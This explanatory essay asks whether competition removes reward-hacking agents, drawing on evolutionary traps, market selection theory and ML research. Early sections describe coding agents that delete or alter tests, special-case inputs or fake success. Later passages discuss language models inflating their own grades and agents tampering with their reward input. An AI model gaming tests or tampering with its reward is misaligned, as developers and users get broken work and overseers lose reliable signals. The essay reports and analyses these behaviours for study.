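# Does competition eliminate reward-hacking agents or trap them?

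## What the claim says about reward, proxies and selection

Reward hacking is a machine learning term for scoring well on a measure in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. The measure is a proxy, something an agent can detect or an evaluator can count that stands in for what matters. Animals and AI systems both act on proxies, and both sometimes meet situations in which the proxy doesn't track what matters. One view is that competition solves this problem, because agents that chase an empty signal waste effort and do worse than rivals that ignore it, so few exploitable agents remain after enough rounds. Testing that view requires some definitions first, because "reward hacking" covers cases in which different parties bear the loss.

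### Why agents run on proxies

An animal cannot measure the energy in a fruit before eating it, but it can taste whether the fruit is sweet. Reed and McDaniel (2006) explain the general liking for sweet food this way in *The Human Sweet Tooth*. Detecting sugar leads an animal to calories, and sweet things are rarely poisonous. Species seem to keep the ability to taste sweetness only where it is useful. *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth* reports that species which routinely eat plants have working sweet receptors, while many strict carnivores have lost theirs through mutation.

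Sweetness fails as a guide when something sweet is harmful or provides little energy. Antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous, and Reed and McDaniel note that it causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. The fruit of the African plant *Pentadiplandra brazzeana* is a milder case. It contains brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to humans but provides little energy. Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues (2016), in *Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*, compared the sweet receptors of 57 primates and other mammals at the two positions needed to taste brazzein. Most Old World monkeys and apes have the form needed to taste it. So most African primates can probably eat the fruit and scatter its seeds while getting very few calories in return.

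The standard AI example comes from programming. Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever behavior earned a high numerical reward on a task more likely. They want correct code, but no program can check correctness in general, so they use tests. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build the tasks from bug reports in public software projects and the changes that fixed those bugs. They return a project to its state before the fix, give the agent the report, and then run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

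An agent can pass such tests by repairing the fault. It can also delete or alter the tests, write code that treats the test inputs as special cases, or make the program exit early with a success signal. *Coding or Cheating?* mainly examines another route, in which the agent finds the finished solution in its copy of the project instead of working it out. Training strengthens all these shortcuts just as it would strengthen a real repair.

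### When a proxy is hackable

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, as when a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting bonus items and never follows the track. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a gap in it. For example, designers wanted an artificially evolved electronic circuit to build its own oscillator, but it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. Developers can fix the first kind by changing what they reward, and the second by repairing the environment.

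Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its expected return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted. Write P(a) for the expected proxy return of policy *a* and T(a) for its expected true return. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, *a* and *b*, such that

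P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table gives the returns of three policies under two proxies, one counting only the attic and the other counting the attic and the bedroom.

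| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy: attic | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If a robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its return under the attic proxy rises from 0 to 1, while its true return falls from 2 to 1. The attic proxy is therefore hackable. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to all three rooms would raise both returns, so a gain on a hackable proxy can also be a true gain. But the attic proxy gives the same score to cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the whole house. Under the proxy that counts two rooms, no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

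The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it instead tosses a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its expected proxy return rises to 0.5 and its expected true return falls to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because both returns are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step always raises one and lowers the other.

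The theorem doesn't show that optimising a hackable proxy will lead to hacking, because the definition of hackability includes pairs of policies that no learning process would ever visit. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Whether hacking occurs in practice depends on how the agent searches for policies. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

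Wireheading is the extreme case, in which an agent produces its own reward signal directly and stops acting on the world. The name goes back to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected rewards such as food. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the machine equivalent as an agent assigning itself high reward "by fiat", for example a game-playing program that tampers with the sensor counting its score.

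Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, work out when tampering maximizes the agent's own reward. Suppose that tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1 per step and that honest work yields at most *r* < 1. With a discount factor γ for future reward, tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while one honest step followed by tampering forever is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering from the start is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*, however much weight the agent gives to the future, so patience alone does not prevent tampering.

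They then trained two small language models on three tasks, and in one condition each model's reward was the grade it gave itself. On summarising news articles, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. With outside grading, both figures were about 0.20. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still got about three quarters of its arithmetic right. An agent may therefore corrupt its reward signal without abandoning the task altogether.

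### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: variation (individuals differ), differential propagation (different types survive and reproduce at different rates) and heredity (parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations). A population changes when all three hold.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this wording of the heredity principle requires too much. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring its members have. Only the trait itself has to be inherited, which is all that Lewontin's later wording requires.

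Lewontin's principles apply to any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural transmission. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, that is already selection. The "competition" in the claim may therefore be only a difference in rates of copying. Godfrey-Smith adds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. This is relevant to AI systems because people choose which of them to develop further. He treats pure culling, in which some members die and none reproduce, as part of the process but not sufficient alone. For example, a company that withdraws a faulty product but builds nothing from the remaining ones is only culling.

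The selection criterion is whatever actually determines which agents multiply, which persist and which disappear. For a wild animal it is offspring; for an AI system it may be profit, a grader's score or user ratings. Fitness is an agent type's expected success at multiplying or persisting under a given selection criterion.

The last clause is necessary because a trait can be beneficial under one criterion and harmful under another. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle in the cytoplasm suppresses the normal particle and so becomes more common inside the mould, but a mould that has only the mutant particle dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture is stable.

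In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, a changed environment makes an animal's proxy go wrong, so the animal prefers an option that lowers its fitness although a better one is available. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this an ecological trap when the animal is choosing a habitat. According to *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019), a researcher demonstrating a trap must show both that animals prefer the option and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well than those choosing another. If the animals merely fail to distinguish the worse option from the better, it is an "equal-preference" trap.

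A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the cue itself. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck more at a red knitting needle with white bands than at an accurate model of a parent's head. Such a stimulus is a trap only if responding to it lowers the animal's chances of surviving or reproducing.

### Who pays for the hack

The argument that competition eliminates exploitable agents fits cases where the animal with the exploitable proxy bears the loss and the source of the reward gains nothing. Examples are a moth that circles a lamp, a dog that drinks antifreeze, and a rat that neglects its food to press a lever for brain stimulation. The moth may waste the night and die. Other things being equal, a moth that ignored lamps would leave more offspring.

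It fits a coding agent that fakes its test results much less well. Training rewards the agent's high score, while the loss falls on the developer who relies on the broken code, or on the customer. Here the exploitable proxy belongs to the evaluator, who took passing tests for working code. A reed warbler with a cuckoo chick in its nest is a similar evaluator. It uses begging calls to judge how much food its brood needs, and the cuckoo chick's call resembles that of a whole brood, so the warbler works harder and the cuckoo grows. Brazzein has the same structure, with the primate's sense of taste as the evaluator and a plant that gets its seeds dispersed using little energy.

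When an agent gains from a hack, selection on the agent favours the hack. Any pressure to remove the weakness it exploits acts on the evaluator, and only to the extent that being fooled makes the evaluator do worse under its own selection criterion. A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses offspring, whereas a software company that ships code with faked tests loses business only if its customers notice and can switch to a competitor.

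Evaluators may sometimes escape a false signal. Western gorillas have mutations at both receptor positions that matter for tasting brazzein, and Guevara and colleagues propose that these could be a counter-adaptation. But they found no statistical sign of positive selection on the receptor gene along the gorilla lineage, so this remains a conjecture.

Wireheading is a handicap for agents that must get something from the outside world to persist, but an advantage wherever the reward signal itself is the selection criterion. It harms a rat because the rat needs food to live. In the experiment by Africa and Ting, inflating its grades did not harm Llama, because the grades were the reward and training strengthened whatever raised them. If users had compared its summaries with a rival's and kept the better model, the same habit would have counted against it.

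### Four possible outcomes

Exploitable agents may disappear because better variants replace them. The claim predicts this outcome, elimination, which depends on five conditions, including that a better variant exists and that the flaw is a disadvantage under the selection criterion. Selection can work very fast when nothing opposes it. Lewontin cites a gene in evening primroses whose pollen outperforms the rival type by 2.7 to 1. At that ratio, the frequency of the rival gene would fall tenfold in 2.3 generations.

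Exploitable agents may also persist, perhaps because no better variant has arisen or because the proxy is right often enough to outweigh its failures. A primate that lost its taste for sweetness would no longer be fooled by brazzein, but it would also be worse at finding ripe fruit.

According to *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, a trap can cause extinction if a population falls below a critical threshold before it adapts. Robertson and Blumstein cite a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that died out in this way. Collapse removes the exploitable agents but leaves no better ones in their place, so it does not support the claim.

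Finally, the hack may spread because agents that use it do better under the selection criterion than agents that don't. The clearest example is coding agents that learn to fake test results during training. A hack can spread among agents while any of the other outcomes happens to the evaluators, at least for a time. Cuckoos can flourish while warblers keep feeding their chicks, but they lose their hosts if the warblers learn to reject the chicks or die out.

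## The argument that competition removes exploitable agents

People have argued for elimination in animals, business firms and learning machines, and the reasoning is much the same each time.

### Death and bankruptcy as a check

In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) gives the biological example of drug addicts, who are less likely to pass on their genes if they care more about the next dose than about food or sex. If a drug is common enough, Tomasik expects evolution eventually to favour animals that find it less rewarding. Boredom may have a similar function, since an animal that never got bored might keep exploiting one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst.

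Tomasik is unsure how much selection explains why few wild animals wirehead. Most animals don't know how to fake their own reward signals, so wireheading might be rare even among newly created agents that had never faced competition. Its rarity in the wild is therefore weak evidence that competition removed the animals that did it.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, extends the argument to any system that learns at two levels. An inner process learns quickly from plentiful feedback that may be misleading, such as points in a game or a company's count of daily users. An outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful but depends on what actually determines survival. Bankruptcy provides only one bit of information about billions of decisions, so it is a poor way to learn. It is still a good check, because success on internal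 measures can't keep a company going once the money has run out.

Gwern's machine learning example is a population of 30 agents that DeepMind researchers trained to play capture-the-flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within each match the agents learned from points, which an agent can earn even while its team loses. After each set of matches, a second process replaced the agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often. It also altered the internal rewards that the agents learned from. If those rewards led some agents into a trap, the second process would in time replace those agents with copies of more successful ones.

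Such a check works only if the agent can't switch it off. Gwern describes the surgeon Paul Brand's attempts to build an artificial sense of pain for people who had lost theirs through leprosy or diabetes. The devices measured heat and pressure and warned patients of danger, but the patients ignored them. When the designers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing, and turned it back on.

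Economists had applied the same reasoning to firms much earlier. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers who are still moving will be, although none of them chose it for its petrol. Alchian compared the imitation of successful firms to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

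Alchian had claimed only that survivors do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. In 1953, Milton Friedman went further and held that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise their profits (reported in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

Alchian also warned that luck can look like skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival therefore does not prove that it did anything right, unless one knows how many firms started out with it.

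### The Lebowski theorem

A prediction by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach seems to count against this argument. In a tongue-in-cheek tweet, which *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reproduces, Bach proposed that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bach thought such an AI would find it much easier to alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips. Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress* had already described clever machines that, instead of doing as they are told like dull ones, first work out whether it would be easier to do the task or to get out of it.

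The "theorem" has no proof, and whether it holds depends on how the agent judges its plans. Suppose an agent can rewrite the code that reports its reward. If it ranks plans by the number the code will report afterwards, the rewrite is the best plan. Africa and Ting calculated that tampering is always worthwhile for this kind of agent. But if the agent ranks plans by its present goals, the rewrite is a bad plan, because the agent would then stop working towards those goals. Tomasik expects that sophisticated AI systems would mostly judge plans by their present goals and so avoid wireheading, but calls this speculative and mentions having heard of real AI systems that wireheaded.

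Bach's prediction and the elimination argument could both be true, because the first is about what a single agent will choose and the second is about which agents will remain. If capable agents differed in how they judged plans, the ones that hacked their rewards would drop out and the others would take over. If every sufficiently capable agent hacked its reward, however, competition could only favour less capable ones. According to the show notes in Lifeboat Foundation's *Simulation #409 Dr. Joscha Bach*, Bach has speculated about something like this in humans, suggesting that our motivational function may be "wrapped up in a big ball of stupid so we don't debug it".

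An agent that hacks its reward doesn't have to be passive, either. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses why advanced reinforcement learners might tamper with the source of their reward and how this could go badly wrong. An agent that kept acting on the world to protect its altered reward wouldn't be wireheading in the full sense, and it might be much harder to remove than an addict who neglects to eat.

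### How fast selection works

Suppose that an exploitable type of agent leaves 1 − *s* offspring for every one that a sound type leaves. The number *s* is the selection coefficient, and *s* = 0.05 means a disadvantage of 5%. Write the odds as the number of exploitable agents divided by the number of sound ones. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 − *s*, so after *t* generations

odds(*t*) = odds(0) × (1 − *s*)^*t*.

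For exploitable agents to shrink from 99% of the population to 1%, their odds have to fall from 99:1 to 1:99. That is a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which takes ln 9,801 / −ln(1 − *s*) generations.

| Disadvantage *s* | Generations from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,186 |
| 0.01 | 914 |
| 0.05 | 179 |
| 0.5 | 13 |

Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes take about two and a half days to go through 179 generations, while an animal with a generation time of one year takes 179 years. If only one agent in a million is sound at the start, the sound type needs about 359 generations to reach 99% at *s* = 0.05, which is only twice as many. But a lone variant may die by chance before it multiplies.

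Removal is also incomplete if the flaw keeps coming back. Suppose a fraction *u* of the sound type's offspring acquire the flaw in each generation. While exploitable agents are rare, selection removes about a fraction *s* of them per generation, so their share settles near *u*/*s*. With *u* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.05, about 2% of the population remains exploitable indefinitely. Gwern uses this kind of balance to explain why selection among human cultures has done little to improve traditional medicine. Cultures rarely die out, and their medical beliefs have little to do with which ones do, so *s* is close to zero, while the beliefs themselves change quickly.

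### Five conditions for removal

The calculation takes a good deal for granted. For competition to remove exploitable agents, five conditions have to hold:

1. Better variants exist.
2. The flaw is inherited, and it is separable from traits that the agent needs.
3. The flaw costs the agent something under the selection criterion.
4. Selection works faster than the environment changes.
5. The population survives until the better variants have taken over.

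Exploitable agents persist if no better variant exists to outcompete them. Tomasik reports a friend's suggestion that junk food, video games and sex with birth control are moving human society towards a mild form of wireheading. These tastes would put humans at a disadvantage against a rival species that lacked them, but no such species exists.

Companies are an example of agents with weak inheritance. They vary and go bankrupt, as Gwern points out, but they cannot copy themselves. A division that a successful company spins off may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, and large differences in efficiency between companies persist for a long time. When the successors of good agents are no better than average, the gains from one round of culling do not carry over to the next.

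A flaw may also share a cause with a useful trait. The taste for sweetness, for example, leads primates to ripe fruit as well as to brazzein. Selection can remove the flaw only if some variant responds less to the lure but still responds to food. Without such a variant, the flaw stays in the population because the trait is useful.

When a hack neither helps nor harms the agent, *s* is zero and only chance changes how common the hack is. If the agent gains from the hack, *s* is negative and the hack spreads. With a 5% advantage, it would rise from 1% of the population to 99% in about 188 generations. The calculation leaves out losses to anyone else, such as the evaluator. Gwern quotes Thomas Carlyle's praise of bankruptcy as the end of every falsehood, but in the same passage Carlyle regrets that the original forger so rarely bore the loss.

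Selection can also penalise agents that do well by their own or their owners' standards. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to withdraw as dividends. Owners who maximise the expected value of their dividends, counting later ones for less, never let the firm's reserves grow beyond a certain level, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive are therefore not the ones that maximise expected profit.

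If the environment changes faster than selection works, selection removes agents that were exploitable under past conditions. Suppose that a new lure replaces the old one every 100 generations and that *s* = 0.05. The exploitable type, starting at 99% of the population, would still make up 37% when the lure changed, and resistance to the old lure might not protect against the new one. Alchian's travellers face the same problem if the petrol stations move to another road. Alchian thought that a firm in a changing environment could not tell whether another action would have worked better, so its trial and error amounts to "survival or death".

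Competitors can change one another's environment. According to Blume and Easley, Nelson and Winter (1982) described an industry in which prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. The most profitable firms reinvest their earnings and come to dominate. Blume and Easley (2002) showed that this may not happen when prices respond to what the firms do. The ranking of firms by profit then depends on which firms hold the capital, so it may keep shifting, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

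Finally, the formula for the odds tracks the proportions of the two types, not the population's size. For example, a population might start with 990 exploitable agents, which leave an average of 0.9 offspring each, and 10 sound ones, which leave 0.95. After 45 generations, about nine exploitable agents and one sound one remain. The sound type's share has risen from 1% to 10%, consistent with the argument, but the population is about to die out.

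### Financial markets as a test case

Economists have worked out the elimination argument in most detail for investors. The market selection hypothesis holds that investors with mistaken beliefs lose their money to better-informed ones and eventually lose their influence on the market. Friedman applied it to currency speculators. The Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarises his argument that speculators who buy a currency when overvalued and sell it when undervalued lose money in the long run and soon have to look for other work.

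An investor's wrong belief about value resembles a faulty proxy because it guides action and should hurt whoever follows it, though the investor isn't hacking a reward. Wealth plays the role that offspring play in natural selection, and theorists can calculate who gains it. Their theorems about idealised markets show which assumptions are enough for error to disappear, but not how often real markets meet them.

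#### When mistaken investors disappear

Repeated bets on a fair coin are the simplest case. In every round, two traders divide all their wealth between a security that pays on heads and one that pays on tails. The accurate trader puts half in each. The mistaken trader believes that heads has a 60% chance, and so puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. Whatever the prices, heads multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One head and one tail multiply it by 0.96, a loss of about 2% per round, so *s* in the earlier arithmetic is about 0.02. With typical luck, the mistaken trader's share of their combined wealth would fall from 99% to 1% in about 450 rounds.

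In 1992 Blume and Easley analysed a more general market in which traders follow rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets. They found that the market favours the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. A trader who saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divides the savings according to the true probabilities has the highest possible rate. If no other trader's rule is as good, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices come to reflect only that trader's beliefs.

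Rationality alone is not enough in this setting. Suppose heads has a 70% chance in the coin game. A trader who knows this but cautiously stakes only 55% on heads will gradually lose wealth to one who wrongly believes the chance is 65% and stakes that much. Blume and Easley found that traders with rational rules can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

The case for elimination is stronger when traders choose both how much to save and what to invest in to suit their own beliefs and tastes. Sandroni studied such an economy in 2000, with long-lived assets that pay dividends, and showed that if some traders have correct expectations and all traders are equally patient, only traders with correct expectations survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended the result to all economies where total consumption stays within fixed bounds and markets are complete, meaning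 that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event.

Mistaken traders end up with nothing because they sell their claims to consumption in the future that actually happens. A trader who believes that a coin has a 60% chance of heads is certain that, over an endless series of tosses, 60% will be heads. Futures in which half are heads seem impossible to this trader, who will give up all consumption in them for more consumption in the others. If the coin is actually fair, half the tosses will be heads, and the trader will have nothing left. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in these economies.

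Patience does affect survival, because an impatient trader spends more now and leaves less to grow. In the fair coin game, the mistaken trader loses about 2% per round through bad bets. Suppose this trader values next round's consumption at 0.98 of this round's, while the accurate trader values it at 0.95. The mistaken trader then gains about 3% per round by saving more, which exceeds the loss from bad bets, and will outlast the accurate trader. Sandroni's result therefore applies only to traders who are equally patient.

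Selection also doesn't always keep the belief that seems closest to the truth. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) models complete markets in which investors estimate the economy's growth rate from its output and a public signal. Only one investor survives in the long run. If investors disagree only about the average growth rate, the one with the most accurate figure survives. But when some investors trust the signal too much and others too little, an investor who wrongly dismisses an informative signal as noise may outlast one who greatly overrates it. In some cases, an investor who takes the signal to mean the opposite of what it does survives, while one who overrates it disappears. Competition removes the investors whose mistakes cost them more, so if no investor is fully accurate, the survivor still holds a mistaken belief. Muraviev's economy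 also grows without limit, which gives less cautious investors an advantage they lack in the bounded economies of Blume and Easley.

#### When mistaken investors survive

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1990 that "noise traders", who act on mistaken beliefs, can earn higher expected returns than rational traders. In their model, each generation of traders lives briefly and then sells to the next. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset and earn a higher expected return for bearing the extra risk. However, as Blume and Easley point out, a high expected return doesn't guarantee survival. An investment that multiplies wealth by either 1.8 or 0.5, with equal probability, has an average return of 15%. But one good round and one bad round multiply wealth by 0.9, so an investor who keeps staking everything on it will almost certainly be ruined.

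In 1991, the same four economists argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. They assumed that outside forces set the prices. Blume and Easley object that traders in such a market aren't really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to dominate an ordinary market, prices would reflect their errors, and rational traders might profit from them.

A better-supported exception comes from Blume and Easley's own 2006 work on incomplete markets, where some of the trades that would expose a mistaken belief are unavailable. If some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price, rational traders may decide that saving isn't worthwhile at such prices and consume more now. That is their best choice, but they then save less than the optimists, and their share of wealth eventually disappears. The third condition fails here because the optimists'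 mistake about the asset raises their fitness by making them save.

Accurate beliefs may also cost money to acquire. Blume and Easley report a 2005 result by Sciubba on a market in which informed traders pay for their information. Uninformed traders don't vanish from this market, because they avoid the expense and prices reveal part of what the informed traders have learned.

Mistaken traders may continue to affect prices even if they lose nearly all their wealth. Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield (2006) studied an economy where, as Muraviev notes, agents care only about what they consume at the end. They found that survival and influence on prices are separate matters. Irrational traders with a negligible share of wealth can still move prices, because they bet heavily on extreme outcomes to which prices are sensitive. Removing the losers also does not guarantee the stable exchange rates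 that Friedman expected. Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* gives an example with lasting shocks to money supply growth, in which speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. With temporary shocks, speculation has the stabilising effect that Friedman described.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, drops the assumption that a mistake always costs the same. The model has two types of traders, disciplined ones and ones who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Let *x* be the share of disciplined traders. The fitness of each type is

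disciplined: *a* + *b*(1 − *x*) − *k*₁

rule-of-thumb: *c* + *dx* − *k*₂

Here *a* and *c* are baseline returns, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the costs of each way of trading. The *b* term is the profit disciplined traders make from other people's errors, which shrinks as errors become rarer. The *d* term is the benefit rule-of-thumb traders get from disciplined traders, who keep prices close to true values and are ready to trade.

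The difference between the two fitnesses is the rate at which the logarithm of the odds changes. In the earlier arithmetic that rate was constant, so one type always won. If *b* and *d* are positive, the advantage of disciplined trading falls as it spreads, and the market can settle at a mixture in which neither type does better:

*x** = (*a* + *b* − *c* − *k*₁ + *k*₂)/(*b* + *d*).

In Zhang's example, *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, *d* is 0.6, disciplined trading costs 0.4, and rule-of-thumb trading costs nothing. From any starting mix of the two types, the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders. With equal costs, it would settle at 62.5%. Rule-of-thumb traders disappear only if disciplined trading costs at least 0.6 less than rule-of-thumb trading. Software that makes disciplined trading cheaper could therefore make rule-of-thumb traders rarer without eliminating them.

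When each type mainly makes conditions worse for the other, the 37.5% mixture can instead become a tipping point. Disciplined traders then take over completely if their share starts above 37.5% and disappear if it starts below. Zhang suggests that a market could switch to this pattern when many traders use similar data and models. These results depend on the signs and sizes of *b* and *d*, which Zhang assumes and has not yet estimated from trading data.

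## Why evolved cues turn into traps

In animals, competition usually produced the exploitable proxies that, according to the elimination argument, it should remove as faults. No animal can count its future descendants before it decides whether to eat, so selection has favoured animals that respond to easily detected cues such as sweetness.

### Why animals want things other than offspring

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything except descendants. An agent that correctly understood the causes and odds in its world would do best if it cared only about descendants. But an agent that misreads its information makes better choices if it also enjoys acts such as eating. Mutation can easily strengthen or weaken an animal's taste for carrots slightly, and selection keeps whichever change works. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects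 on health would require a far more complicated brain, and no individual could learn the link between particular nutrients and healthy births quickly enough to use it.

In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It has probability *p* if the agent accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent receives only noisy signals of *p* and *q*, and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let Δ = *p* − *q* be the true advantage of accepting and δ the agent's estimate of it. The agent values success at 1 and the act of accepting at *y*, so it accepts when *y* + δ > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the value of *y* with the highest fitness satisfies

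E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

Whenever the agent is exactly undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. A bonus of zero is best only if they are equally good on average when the agent estimates them to be equal.

In one example, the probability *p* that eating succeeds is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. Rejecting food always has a one-third chance of success, but the agent's signal of that chance is pure noise with an average of one half. The agent therefore tends to overrate rejecting food, and the best bonus for eating is 1/3. This bonus raises the agent's success rate from 50% to about 52.5%, compared with 55.6% under perfect information.

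The same bonus becomes a handicap if the environment changes. Suppose food becomes so plentiful that rejecting a meal succeeds two thirds of the time. An agent without the bonus now succeeds 66.7% of the time and an agent with it 59.9%, a disadvantage of about 10%. At that rate, agents with the bonus would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 86 generations. This would happen only if agents without the bonus already existed and food stayed plentiful throughout, since a famine would reverse the trend.

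Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, reached a similar result for agents that learn. They specified fitness separately from reward, and defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness over a range of environments. In their first experiment, a simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one unit of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and none for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 0.1 probability per step of becoming thirsty again.

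Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty, and by 0.01 if it was not. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. But when that penalty was too large, agents drank so much that they ate too seldom.

In a second experiment, closed boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive in itself, so the agent opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could eat as soon as food appeared. If the food had never come, the same reward would have kept it opening empty boxes. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe such rewards as partly making up for an agent's limited computing power. An agent that could foresee the value of water or boxes would not need them.

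### How a trap forms

*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes three ways a habitat can become a trap. Its cues may grow stronger, its quality may fall, or both may happen together.

Stronger cues can also trap animals choosing a mate. According to Robertson and Blumstein, male giant jewel beetles recognise females by their size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture. One type of brown beer bottle had bumps around its base, and males mobbed discarded bottles while ignoring fertile females nearby. The trap ended when the manufacturer removed the bumps. Someone who saw only that the beetles had stopped courting bottles might have credited natural selection, although the beetles had not changed.

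The Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard became trapped when the quality of its preferred habitat fell. People planted trees there, which gave the lizard's predators somewhere to perch, but the lizards still preferred that habitat. Robertson and Blumstein report that the trap wiped out one of the two remaining populations.

Both changes affected indigo buntings in an experiment by Weldon and Haddad, which Robertson and Hutto review. These birds like to nest near forest edges. The researchers cut clearings with unusually long, winding edges, which attracted older males and probably also nest predators. Birds in the clearings with more edge raised fewer young.

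Robertson and Hutto call a trap severe if animals prefer the worse option. Such a trap draws animals out of good habitat, so it should do more damage than an equal-preference trap, in which they prefer neither option. But even a severe trap may persist if it covers little ground. If 2% of a population enters a trap and those animals lose half their offspring, a variant that avoided the trap would have an advantage of only about 1%. By the earlier arithmetic, the variant would take 914 generations to rise from 1% of the population to 99%.

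The second condition for removal is that the flaw can be separated from useful traits, which is harder to judge. A beetle that ignored everything brown and bumpy would be safe from bottles but would never find a mate. Whether a mutation could remove the response to bottles and leave the response to mates depends on how the beetle's senses and brain process the cue. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (Robertson and Chalfoun, 2016) says that biologists still understand these mechanisms poorly.

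### What counts as proof

Proving a trap requires measuring both preference and fitness, which most early studies did not do. Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that others had cited as showing one. Only eight included a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met the full standard.

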